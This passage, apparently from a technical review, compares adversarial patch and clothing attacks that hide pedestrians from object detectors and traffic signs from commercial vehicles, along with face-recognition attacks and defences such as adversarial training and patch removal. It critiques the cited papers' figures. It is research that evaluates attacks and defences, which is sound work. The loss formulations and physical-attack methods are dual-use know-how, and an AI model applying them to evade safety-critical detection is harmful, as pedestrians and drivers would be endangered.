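Adding the losses of six detectors produced a patch that was less effective than one made using Faster R-CNN alone, on every detector in the table. Reweighting the losses reversed this result. On five of the six surrogates, the reweighted patch also outperformed the patch made for that surrogate alone. On DETR, the reweighted patch reduced AP to half the level reached with the Faster R-CNN patch.

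Averaged over the six surrogates, AP was 26.0 with the plain sum, 27.2 with only the global factor, 25.5 with only the local factor and 6.2 with both. Each factor had little effect alone, but together they lowered AP by about 20 points. This could reflect a real interaction or one lucky training run, and repeating each version with several random starts would show which. AdaEA, an earlier adaptive ensemble method, averaged 10.7 on the same detectors, which gives some independent support for adaptive weights in general. Perhaps weighting matters much more with six detectors than with AdvAD's two.

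### TriPatch: attacking three stages

TriPatch returns to one surrogate at a time but attacks more of its outputs. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that an attack on confidence alone leaves the box positions intact, so later stages may recover the person. Their loss therefore has three main terms, plus a fourth that keeps the patch's colours and smoothness realistic:

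- The first lowers the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person".
- The second lowers the overlap between those boxes and the true ones, giving more weight to confident boxes.
- The third targets non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicate boxes.

For two confident boxes $i$ and $j$, the third term is

$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}-\tau}\big)\,c_i c_j$$

where $\mathrm{IoU}_{ij}$ is their overlap, $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their confidences, and τ is the overlap at which the detector deletes duplicates. The paper says that this term makes boxes suppress one another. But lowering it pushes boxes apart, and boxes that don't overlap survive non-maximum suppression. The term can help to hide a person only by lowering the confidences, which the first term already does. Removing any of the three terms did weaken the attack on YOLOv5, so the third has some use, but probably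 not for the stated reason.

On INRIA, scored in the same way as T-SEA, TriPatch lowered the mAP of its own surrogates to between 0.9 (YOLOv2) and 28.4 (Faster R-CNN). The mAP was no higher than 45 for any pair of surrogate and victim. The paper reports that TriPatch beats T-SEA on all eight detectors, but it lists an mAP of 31.2 for T-SEA on Faster R-CNN, whereas T-SEA's own paper reports 3.1 when Faster R-CNN is the surrogate. T-SEA's own white-box results are better than TriPatch's on five of the six detectors that both papers attacked directly. Different patch sizes or settings may explain the gap, so TriPatch's lead is uncertain.

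### AdvSerial's transfer matrix

*T-SEA* and the reweighting paper both suggest that a patch can transfer between very different detectors. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *AdvSerial* that success depends heavily on the direction of transfer.

AdvSerial is an attack on roadside pedestrian detectors. It spreads a repeating pattern over clothing that covers about 85% of the body, and renders a moving 3D figure from many angles, including from above. One loss term lowers the confidence of the box that best fits the person. Another covers eight consecutive frames and adds a penalty when the detector finds the person again after missing them, which is larger the longer the run of misses.

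The team made a patch using each of several detectors trained on COCO, then tested it on the others. The table gives the attack success rates that the paper highlights.

| Patch made on | Victim | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2 | 87.05 |
| YOLO detectors | Faster R-CNN | 3.81–29.90 |
| Deformable DETR | YOLO detectors | 74.10–74.67 |
| YOLO detectors | Deformable DETR | 16.19–61.90 |

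The lowest miss rate for Faster R-CNN in the matrix, 3.81%, shows no adversarial transfer, because plain white, grey and random patches made it miss more people, 5.5% to 6.3%. The same plain patches made YOLOv2 miss 13% to 17%, so some of the difference between the victim detectors does not come from the adversarial pattern.

The paper gives two conflicting success rates for AdvSerial's YOLOv2 patch on Faster R-CNN. The matrix lists 29.90%, but a separate comparison of methods lists 79.24% and says that all its patches were made on YOLOv2. Different test sets probably don't explain the gap, because nearly all the percentages in both places correspond to whole numbers of images out of 525. The matrix figure looks more believable, since the seven rival patches in the comparison reached only 20% to 30% on Faster R-CNN. The 79.24% may come from a patch made on Faster R-CNN itself.

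### What explains the pattern?

Huang, Ren and colleagues conclude that patches mostly exploit biases specific to a detector family. They attribute the weak, asymmetric transfer between families to mismatched detection heads and training objectives.

The difference between Deformable DETR's head and YOLO's can't by itself explain the asymmetry in transfer, because it is the same in both directions. Something has to make one detector a better surrogate or an easier victim. Size is one candidate, because Deformable DETR needs about ten times as much computation per image as the small YOLOv5 in the test. Bayer and colleagues trained 280 patches, tested them on 28 detectors, and found that larger surrogates usually produced patches that transferred better.

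Detector family also explains the results on newer YOLO detectors poorly. AdvSerial's YOLOv2 patch lowered recall to 63.8% on YOLOv8n and 67.1% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92.4% on YOLOv12n. That is about as weak as the poorest transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, even though YOLOv12n is also a one-stage YOLO detector. However, YOLOv12n has a different, attention-based backbone.

The matrix doesn't separate the effect of the backbone from that of the detector family. The YOLO detectors use variants of Darknet, while Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR both use ResNet-50, so weak transfer from YOLO to the other two could reflect the backbone rather than the head. In the whole-image tests, perturbations often transferred between families when all the detectors had a ResNet-50 backbone. But a backbone mismatch applies equally in both directions, as a head mismatch does, so it doesn't explain why Deformable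 DETR's patch works so well on YOLO.

Transformers are not good surrogates in general either. In Bayer's tests, patches made on RT-DETR, another transformer-based detector, were among the worst at transferring. RT-DETR was also more vulnerable to patches from most YOLO groups than to its own. Deformable DETR's success in AdvSerial therefore can't extend to the whole family, unless differences between the two studies' patches and scenes reversed the result.

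A model's training may also affect how well patches transfer to it. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested patches designed for convolutional detectors on image classifiers. The patches fooled one classifier 40.04% of the time and another 99.97% of the time, although the two shared the same basic ViT architecture and differed in training. The study didn't test plain or random patches for comparison, so the classifiers may just differ in how well they handle any patch.

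A direct test would change one component at a time. Researchers could train one-stage, two-stage and transformer-based heads on the same ResNet-50 backbone with the same images, then make patches on each. If the family explanation is right, transfer should fall sharply between these detectors, even though only the head and its training objective differ. Researchers could then keep the head and replace ResNet-50 with Darknet. An easier check is to compare Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR in the existing matrix, since they share a backbone but not a family. The paper's discussion leaves this pair out. Training several patches per surrogate would also help, since a single run can be unusually good or bad.

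Each victim also needs its own control. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), the smallest and largest detectors of one YOLO version differed by about 20 AP points on an unoptimised pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares every victim's result with that of a control patch of the same size.

### Why TriPatch reports strong transfer

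TriPatch claims strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, which seems to conflict with AdvSerial. Comparing the two papers requires knowing which detector was the victim in each TriPatch result, but the headings of its main table put the victims in the rows, while the text says they are in the columns.

The text is probably right, because the patch that does the most damage to a detector is usually the one made on it. This holds for five of the eight detectors on INRIA if the victims are in the columns, but for only one if they are in the rows. If the headings were right, a patch made on Faster R-CNN would also have worked less well on that detector than almost any other patch did.

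The next table compares four papers by the range of mAP or AP left on INRIA, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Tan row uses Faster R-CNN with VGG16.

| Paper | Plain patch on Faster R-CNN | YOLO patches on Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN patch on YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 60–63 | 16–49 | 4–14 |
| Yan, Xiang and colleagues | 62–73 | 39–70 | 7–11 |
| TriPatch | – | 32–44 | 1–37 |
| Tan and colleagues | 87–88 | 61–86 | 76–87 |

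On this reading, TriPatch and AdvSerial both find that Faster R-CNN is hard to attack with patches trained on YOLO. Their results differ on how hard, and three differences in protocol could explain much of the gap.

The first is that TriPatch did not test a plain patch as a control. In T-SEA's tests, which used the same photographs and scoring, a plain grey square reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP from 100 to 62. If TriPatch's squares cover a similar area, more than half of the apparent damage from its YOLO patches may come from covering part of the image. Covering may also explain why TriPatch's scores are lower on COCO than on INRIA for every surrogate attacked directly, because Bayer's team found that plain and random patches do much more harm on COCO.

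The second is the score. AdvSerial counts the people missed at a fixed confidence threshold, while TriPatch's matrix gives mAP, which can fall for reasons other than missed people. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) found cases where the attack that reduced mAP more hid fewer people. Sometimes the detector split one person into two boxes, one on the head and another over the patch and lower body. The two measures also differed widely for the plain patches, which lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by nearly 40 points in T-SEA's tests but made it miss only about 6% of people in AdvSerial's.

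The third is the task. TriPatch pastes a flat square onto ordinary photographs of pedestrians, whereas AdvSerial wraps its pattern around a moving body filmed from above. AdvSerial covers more of the person, which should help it, but its pattern also has to work despite folds and steep angles. AdvSerial's training targets the surrogate's confidence over whole sequences, while TriPatch's also disturbs the box positions. Either difference could affect transfer, and neither paper isolates its effect.

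Tan's results are the exception in the other direction, because the Faster R-CNN patch hardly affected YOLO. The VGG16 backbone may be responsible. But the patch was also weak on its own surrogate, where it left an AP of 51, compared with 3 for the patch in *T-SEA*, so this result is weak evidence about transfer between families.

The simplest way to settle the dispute is to run the existing patches from both papers on the same photographs and measure both mAP and the number of missed people. Every victim should also be tested with a grey patch of equal area. Until then, a tester who doesn't know the victim's design should not rely on a small YOLO surrogate. In the reweighting paper, patches made on YOLOv3-tiny and YOLOv4-tiny left Faster R-CNN at 65 and 70, no better than the plain patches, while a single patch made on Faster R-CNN brought every YOLO detector below 11.

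## Object detection: printed patches, cameras and vehicles

Like any transferred example, a printed patch must work on a detector that wasn't used to make it. It must also work after being printed on paper or cloth and recorded by a camera. Printers can't reproduce every colour, distance shrinks the pattern to a few pixels, and a slanted view squeezes it. Sunlight and shadow change its brightness, movement blurs it, and an arm or a fold of cloth may hide part of it.

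### Averaging over simulated conditions

The usual way to prepare a patch for this is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. Instead of minimising the loss on one fixed picture, the attacker minimises its average over many simulated conditions. For a patch $p$, this means

$$\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t\sim T}\big[L\big(A(x,\,t(p))\big)\big]$$

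Here $x$ is a training photograph and $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change of brightness, drawn from a chosen distribution $T$. $A$ pastes the transformed patch into the photograph, and $L$ is the surrogate's loss, which is low when the detector misses the object. At each step, the attacker draws a few transformations and uses the gradient of the loss averaged over them. Thys and colleagues use this method when they randomly change their patch during training.

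Input transformations in attacks on classifiers have almost the same formula as EOT, but their purpose is to reduce overfitting to the surrogate. EOT imitates what the camera will record, so $T$ should match the place where the patch will be used. Athalye and colleagues found that covering a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object.

The EOT experiments used Inception-v3, with full access to the model. In simulation, 200 altered textures for 3D objects produced the chosen wrong label in an average of 83.4% of random views. The researchers then added camera noise, lighting and the printer's colour errors to the simulation and 3D-printed two objects, a turtle and a baseball. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59 of 100. Two objects are too few to show how much printing reduces the success rate,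 and they were not tested on other models.

### Why plain images need their own score

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, argue that success under EOT is no substitute for success on the plain image. If a detector gives a person a confidence of 0.7 in the plain view and 0.1 in each of nine simulated views, the average is 0.16, but a system with a threshold of 0.5 would still report the person in the plain view. Heavy blur or darkness also lowers a detector's scores without any patch, so a high success rate under simulated conditions may have little to do with the patch. A patch that works only on the plain image will probably fail outdoors, so a test report needs both success rates.

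Their own attack relies on queries, but its scoring rule would suit any patch test. An attack counts as successful only if, on the plain image, it lowers confidence in the original top class by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or below. Adding EOT to the optimisation changed this success rate by at most about two percentage points on each of three detectors. The results don't include success rates under the simulated conditions, so they don't show how far the two measures differ in practice.

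In a small physical test, MohajerAnsari and colleagues photographed bottles with a printed patch on them under four conditions. YOLOv5's top prediction was a chair in one photograph and a television in another. In the other two, which showed different bottles, the top prediction was still "bottle", with confidences of 0.41 and 0.81, but the box was badly placed. The paper presents all four as errors caused by the patch, but the last two would not count under its own rule for digital images.

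### Early adversarial clothing

Thys and colleagues used a flat cardboard patch, but clothing bends as its wearer moves. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, added this movement to the simulated conditions. They filmed a person in a checkerboard shirt, located the corners of the squares in each frame and matched them between frames. They then fitted a thin plate spline, a smooth formula for how far each point on the shirt moves:

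$$\Delta(q) = a_0 + a_1 u + a_2 v + \sum_{i} c_i\, U\big(\lVert q_i - q\rVert\big), \qquad U(r) = r^2\log r$$

Here $q=(u,v)$ is a point on the shirt, the $q_i$ are the matched corners, and the $a$ and $c$ values are fitted. One such formula gives the horizontal movement and another gives the vertical movement. The first three terms shift, stretch or slant the whole pattern, and the sum bends it locally. The team also fitted a model of how colours change between the file and the printed shirt.

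With YOLOv2 as both surrogate and victim, the shirt succeeded 74% of the time digitally and 57% physically. The patch from Thys and colleagues, printed on a shirt, succeeded 18% of the time. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020), which also accounts for wrinkles, viewing angle and partial covering, reports a digital success rate of 86.56%. In physical tests on YOLOv2, the rate was up to 100% when the wearer stood still and 77% when they moved.

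These results show that printing and movement reduce success even when the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. Xu and colleagues also note that transfer between models drops sharply in physical conditions, so they optimised one shirt against YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together. They adjusted the weight given to each detector during optimisation, as DOEPatch later did.

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) studied transfer more systematically in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, using digital patches, posters and clothes. Their loss ignores candidate boxes that already score far below the detection threshold, so the optimisation focuses on boxes that could still reveal the person. In digital tests, a patch trained against YOLOv2 cut the AP of a Faster R-CNN from 82.2 to 21.5, compared with 50.0 for a grey patch. A patch trained against that Faster R-CNN was less effective on YOLOv3, leaving an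 AP of 40.2, compared with 65.6 for a grey patch. Several later studies found that patches transferred better from Faster R-CNN to YOLO than the other way round, so which direction works better probably depends on how researchers train the patch as well as on the detectors.

### AdvAD and AdvSerial in front of a camera

Zhu and colleagues ran two physical tests of AdvAD, the ensemble attack on driving systems. They first printed whole images that already contained the patch and photographed the prints. This tests colour reproduction and the camera, but not how a patch looks at different angles or distances from the objects around it. They then placed printed patches in real scenes, including vehicles outdoors and people indoors. They claim high success rates but show only example pictures, without a rate or the number of photographs, so the tests show that the attack can work after printing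 but not how often.

Huang and colleagues give much more detail for AdvSerial, their clothing pattern for evading roadside cameras. They mounted a surveillance camera 3 metres high indoors and 5 metres high outdoors, and filmed ten videos of people moving in six ways. A detection counted only if it had the right class, a confidence above 0.5 and an overlap with the true box above 0.5. The table gives the percentage of detections YOLOv5n still made, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The other three patterns come from earlier attacks.

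| Clothing | Standing | Turning | Swinging arms | Walking | Running | Sneaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NatPatch | 75.4 | 79.2 | 88.7 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 72.9 |
| AdvTexture | 8.4 | 21.7 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 48.9 | 16.8 |
| AdvReal | 14.4 | 23.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 41.8 | 12.5 |
| AdvSerial | 8.7 | 17.6 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 15.8 | 7.5 |

AdvSerial did best in every posture except standing, but its own weakest result was on people walking, as most people near a roadside camera are. Its pattern was made on YOLOv5n, so this is a white-box result, as is the main physical result, in which YOLOv5 missed the person in 392 of 525 photographs (75%). The paper averages the indoor and outdoor results and gives no separate outdoor rate.

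Patterns generated using YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 hid the wearer from detectors at most viewing angles but failed almost completely at a few angles from behind. Poor light reduced the detectors' range by 2 to 5 metres even when people wore ordinary clothing, so a test in the dark needs a control with ordinary clothing in the same light.

In simulated video, the effect also depended on how the system tracked people. AdvSerial increased the longest run of missed frames from 10 to 74 with DeepSort, which links detections across frames. The longest run rose only from 6 to 8 with SiamRPN++, which matches an image template instead of relying on a detector.

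### Lower mAP does not always mean a missed pedestrian

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* argues that mAP is a poor measure of whether a vehicle will react to a person in its path, which is the important question for a driving system. When a patch splits one pedestrian into two boxes, or shrinks the box to the upper body, mAP can fall as if the detector had missed the person, even though a vehicle could still brake in response to the remaining detection. The usual attack success rate for detectors has the same weakness if it uses mAP's overlap rule.

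The study proposes a practical attack success rate (PASR). The tester selects images in which the detector finds at least one person, then puts the patch on everyone in them. The attack succeeds on an image if at least one of those people no longer overlaps with any detected box.

The next table shows results on Faster R-CNN for patches made on YOLOv2, averaged over eight datasets. P³A is the study's own attack. The third column is the percentage of people without a sufficiently overlapping box.

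| Patch | mAP | People missed under the usual rule (%) | PASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.5 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.7 | 24.4 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial T-shirt | 62.9 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| P³A | 27.0 | 52.6 | 47.5 |

T-SEA lowers mAP by 29 points more than a random patch does, but its PASR is only three points higher. The 2019 T-shirt pattern leaves mAP higher than T-SEA does, yet it completely hides someone in many more images. This is strong evidence against using mAP alone to judge how dangerous a patch is. The usual success rate also ranks the T-shirt above T-SEA, so just counting missed people would correct part of the problem.

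PASR counts an image as a success if anyone in it disappears, so crowded scenes make an attack look stronger. If each of ten people independently had a 10% chance of disappearing, the attack would succeed on about 65% of images. PASR can also understate danger, because a hidden pedestrian counts as detected if a neighbour's box touches theirs. The study's assumption that a vehicle would brake for a partial box was not tested on a driving system.

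P³A's loss multiplies each box's confidence by its overlap with the person, so the attack must lower either the confidence or the overlap of every strong candidate box. P³A also adds padding around half of the training images so that people take up less of the picture, as they do in high-resolution driving footage. On seven driving datasets, with YOLOv2 as the surrogate, these changes raised the average PASR on unseen detectors from 35.9% for T-SEA to 47.7%.

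The researchers also drove towards a person at about 7 km/h, filming with a phone inside the car. The person stood still, facing the camera, with an A4 sheet on their chest. When the sheet was blank, the detector found the person with confidence above 0.9. When it showed P³A, YOLOv4-tiny missed the person for 69 frames in a row, or 2.3 seconds. For three older patches, the longest runs of missed frames were 5 to 12 frames.

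The blank sheet is a useful control, but the trial used one stationary person, and the variation between repeated runs isn't reported. The long gap occurred only once the car was within about 4 metres. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so it would have to start braking much earlier, when the patch was less effective. The trial is therefore more relevant to slow manoeuvres, such as parking, than to ordinary driving. The description also doesn't identify the surrogate, so it is unclear whether the result shows transfer between detectors.

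### Traffic signs and commercial vehicles

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled one commercial in-car sign reader in real driving. A result on one system shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more vehicles in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, published at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They used four recent vehicles from popular brands and tried three published attacks that hide signs by adding stickers. They made each attack separately on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two vehicles could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, vehicle and sign. The team drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph on an empty car-park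 roof. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

All the vehicles read the unaltered signs correctly every time. Of the 30 combinations, 28 never succeeded and two succeeded on all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Their results also poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successes came from an attack with a published transfer rate of 18.9%. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed every time, although its paper had reported success on a commercial vehicle.

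The low rate probably isn't due to errors in rebuilding the attacks. The original code was not public, but the team consulted the original researchers, and the rebuilt attacks roughly matched or beat the published ones in white-box tests. However, each combination was run only three times, and an attack that fails all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%.

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the shortfall is spatial memorization, their term for a vehicle storing the signs it detects. They showed each vehicle a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four vehicles still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every moment when the vehicle could detect and store it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

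If a vehicle has $m$ independent chances to detect the sign and the attack succeeds each time with probability $x$, the success rates for a whole approach are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If an attack has five chances and a 50% success rate at each, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign all five times and a 97% chance of making one appear at least once. The team applied a more detailed version of this model to tests on six research detectors. The average transfer rate for hiding attacks fell from 39.1%, averaged over distances, to 12.6% for a whole approach, which is much closer to the result on commercial vehicles.

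But memory doesn't explain which vehicles resisted the attacks:

| Vehicle and sign | Remembered the hidden sign | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| First, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Second, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Second, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Third, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Fourth, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Every attack failed on the one vehicle without this memory, and both successes were on a vehicle that had it. Memory may still have made the attacks harder, but some of the failures must be due to ordinary poor transfer. The chances in the model are also independent, while real results at neighbouring distances are likely to be similar. If a pattern tends to work either throughout the approach or not at all, multiplying the rates gives too low a success rate.

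The slow test speed may have lowered the rate too. Covering 50 metres takes about 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The team's model assumes that the detector has one chance per second and that hiding succeeds 80% of the time at each chance. Hiding would then succeed over the full distance less than 1% of the time at 5 mph and more than 40% of the time at 30 mph. The model leaves out motion blur and other effects of speed, so only a test at road speed, on a closed track, could show how much speed really matters.

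Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the sign-reading vehicles sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts every vehicle sold by five brands, but they tested only four models, and other models may use different software.

The low success rate also applies only to hiding signs. For one of the published methods, the team used their model to estimate transfer success over a vehicle's whole approach to a sign, and got 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making one appear. They did not try false signs on the vehicles, so the commercial results are not evidence that the vehicles resist that kind of attack. A manufacturer testing its own system should test both attacks and count each complete approach to a sign as one trial.

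## Measuring defences with transferred examples

After a system fails a transfer test, its operator may add a defence and retest with the same adversarial examples. This tends to overstate how well the defence works, because whoever made the examples wasn't trying to get past it.

### The main kinds of defence

Input filters, such as JPEG compression or blurring, remove fine detail from each image before the model processes it, which can destroy a faint perturbation. They need little computation and no changes to the model, but they also degrade ordinary images. Kilany and Mahfouz describe a variant, purification, that cleans only the images a detector has flagged as adversarial, so that the cleaning does not cause genuine users to be rejected.

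Adversarial training changes the model instead. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the correct answers for the attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training of the model's parameters θ. Running attacks makes training slower. Kilany and Mahfouz also warn that a model trained this way may resist the attacks used in training but not others.

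Filters do little against a patch because the attacker can make its colours as strong as they like. Patch defences therefore try to find the patch and blur it or black it out before the detector processes the image. Some use a trained network to find it, while others look for signs such as unusually abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

### Faces: a fixed set of examples

Zhong and Deng used TALFW, their altered version of LFW, to test four defences on one ResNet-50 recogniser trained with the ArcFace loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50%.

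| Defence | LFW | TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.78 | 54.15 |
| Selective dropout | 99.52 | 72.77 |
| JPEG compression | 99.55 | 73.93 |
| Gaussian blur | 99.57 | 77.95 |
| Adversarial training | 99.62 | 82.17 |

The JPEG compression was harsh, at quality 20 out of 100. Selective dropout switches off the 5% of filters that attacks disturb most in each of four layers. Zhong and Deng did adversarial training on examples made with FIM, the plain embedding attack.

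Adversarial training cut errors on TALFW from about 2,750 to 1,070 out of 6,000 pairs, but the model still got more than one pair in six wrong. On the ordinary photographs in LFW, errors rose from about 13 to 23. The loss of accuracy could be larger at a strict FAR, which LFW has too few pairs to test.

The undefended ArcFace model was also unusually weak. The VGGFace2 recogniser scored 71.47% on TALFW without a defence, almost as high as the ArcFace model with selective dropout. The ArcFace model may resemble the surrogates used to create TALFW more closely. If so, a defence can raise its score partly by making it less like those surrogates, which wouldn't help against an attacker whose surrogate better matches the defended model.

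### Faces: hardened models against a newer attack

An adversarially trained ("hardened") model can pass an older transfer test and fail a newer one. Zhou and colleagues tested DPA, which attacks 17 versions of the surrogate at once, on four hardened recognisers from their 2022 BPFA paper. The table shows impersonation success rates in per cent at a FAR of 0.1%. All the attacks used MobileFace as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

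| Attack | Ordinary IRSE50 | Hardened IRSE50 | Average of four hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIM | 73.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| DFANet | 86.4 | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| BPFA | 95.5 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
| Input diversity | 97.3 | 18.2 | 19.4 |
| DPA | 98.2 | 66.4 | 59.0 |

Hardening IRSE50 stops 94% of the FIM attacks that previously succeeded, but only about a third of the DPA attacks. Input diversity and DPA appear equally strong against the ordinary IRSE50, so a tester who compared them only on that model would not learn how much their strength differs against the hardened version.

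One of the four hardened models is a MobileFace, which has the same architecture as the surrogate. Without it, DPA's average success rate is 54.8%, so the close match accounts for little of DPA's success. Hardening still helped, for example by reducing DPA's success rate on FaceNet from 90.8% to 42.6%.

### Faces: edits to appearance

Adversarial training with pixel noise prepares a model poorly for attacks that change a person's apparent age, pose or expression. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *STYLEAT*, train recognisers on such edits. They needed an attack fast enough to run during training, so they built BoundStyle, which uses the face generator StyleGAN3. It first finds the latent vector $l$ from which the generator $G$ reproduces the photograph, then looks for a small change to that vector:

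$$\min_{\delta}\; s\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\,F(x_e)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\beta$$

Here $F$ gives the recogniser's embedding of a face after cropping, $x_e$ is an enrolled photograph of the same person, $s$ is the cosine similarity and β limits the edit. The attack is therefore a form of dodging. It takes about 8 seconds per image, compared with 79 for DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack.

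StyleAT fine-tunes the recogniser on ordinary photographs, on faces edited by a three-step version of BoundStyle, and on edited faces with pixel noise added. For each, it uses a triplet loss:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(a,n) - s(a,p) + \mu\big)$$

where $a$ is the embedding of the (possibly attacked) photograph, $p$ comes from another photograph of the same person, and $n$ comes from the most similar stranger in the batch. The loss reaches zero when the right person scores higher than the stranger by at least the margin μ. Shapira's team included the noise because DiffPrivate seems to add faint pixel changes along with its visible edits.

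StyleAT's benefit depends greatly on which model the attacker uses. When DiffPrivate altered LFW photographs at its largest budget, an undefended RepVGG recogniser matched 38.0% of them to the right person. The StyleAT version matched 88.9% of photographs transferred from the undefended model, a gain of 51 percentage points. When the attacker used the defended model itself, the StyleAT version matched 50.0%, a gain of 12 points.

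At this budget, people also found it much harder to recognise the faces, so these figures are for an extreme case. With BoundStyle at a moderate budget (β = 2), StyleAT raised the white-box figure for the same recogniser from 69.4% to 84.7%. But on VGG-Face photographs, the white-box gain for a ResNet recogniser at the largest budgets was under one point for both attacks.

Accuracy on unaltered faces hardly changed, but the tests used only 372 pairs and a loose FAR of 1%. Training each recogniser takes about four days on eight graphics processors, after roughly nine processor-days of preparation.

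The results for filters show why one attack is not enough to judge a defence. On examples made against the undefended ResNet, the diffusion-based filter DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Diffusion can remove faint noise, but BoundStyle changes the face's visible features instead, for example by making it look ten years older.

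### Detection: finding and removing patches

Patch removal looks very effective when attackers don't account for it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences with 94 patches, each made with full access to the detector but not designed to evade the defence. Averaged over 11 detectors, average precision (AP) for detecting people was 30.7 without a defence and about 76 with each of the three best methods, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard. However, PAD takes around 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for live video.

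NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected the detector best. A tester should therefore measure how many people the detector finds after the defence has run, not how well the defence outlines the patch. In physical tests, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches and removed them, and counting only the patches it found would miss this error.

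Defences that learn from examples of patches can fail on unfamiliar ones. SAC, which uses a network to outline patches, achieved an AP of only 4.2 on one type of patch. Its AP rose to 71.3 after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on a larger collection that did not contain that type. The same retraining raised the AP of another defence, Ad-YOLO, only from 18.3 to 22.4. Kumar and Agarwal found a similar problem when they trained classifiers to tell patched images from clean ones. Features from the convolutional network VGG16 worked best for patches seen in training, with accuracy around 99%, but features from a vision transformer worked better for unseen patches.

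Attackers who know about a defence can design a patch to evade it, which researchers call an adaptive attack. In the benchmark, NAPGuard raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 46 to 86. In a separate test, PBCAT used patches designed both to fool the detector and to evade NAPGuard, and NAPGuard raised AP only from 37 to 47. The two tests used different patches, so the comparison is rough, but most of NAPGuard's protection seems to depend on the attacker not knowing about it.

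Certified defences avoid this problem by guaranteeing correct detection for any patch pattern, provided the patches stay within a stated number and size. In Zheng's tests with one patch, YOLOv3 had an AP of about 69 with either of two certified defences, compared with 87 with NutNet. NutNet offers no guarantee, so an operator who expects determined attackers might reasonably prefer a certified defence despite its lower AP.

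### Detection: PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, harden the detector itself by training it on strong local changes and faint global ones at the same time:

1. For about half of the objects in a training photograph, choose a square at random near the middle of the object's box, with sides 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
2. Divide it into 64 smaller squares and keep the half where the detector's loss is most sensitive to change.
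3. Alter pixel values by up to 64 in those squares and by up to 4 across the whole image, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Train the detector on the altered photograph, then repeat.

The random position matters because a patch always in the middle would teach the detector where the box is. To save time, one backward pass supplies the gradients for both the attack and the training. Hardening Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for adversarial training with global noise alone.

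The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people when the attacker has full access to the detector and its defence. AdvPatch is the square patch of Thys and colleagues, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT cover the clothing of a rendered 3D figure. The clean scores are for the photographs used with AdvPatch.

| Defence | Clean | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
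| Jedi (patch removal) | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on global noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

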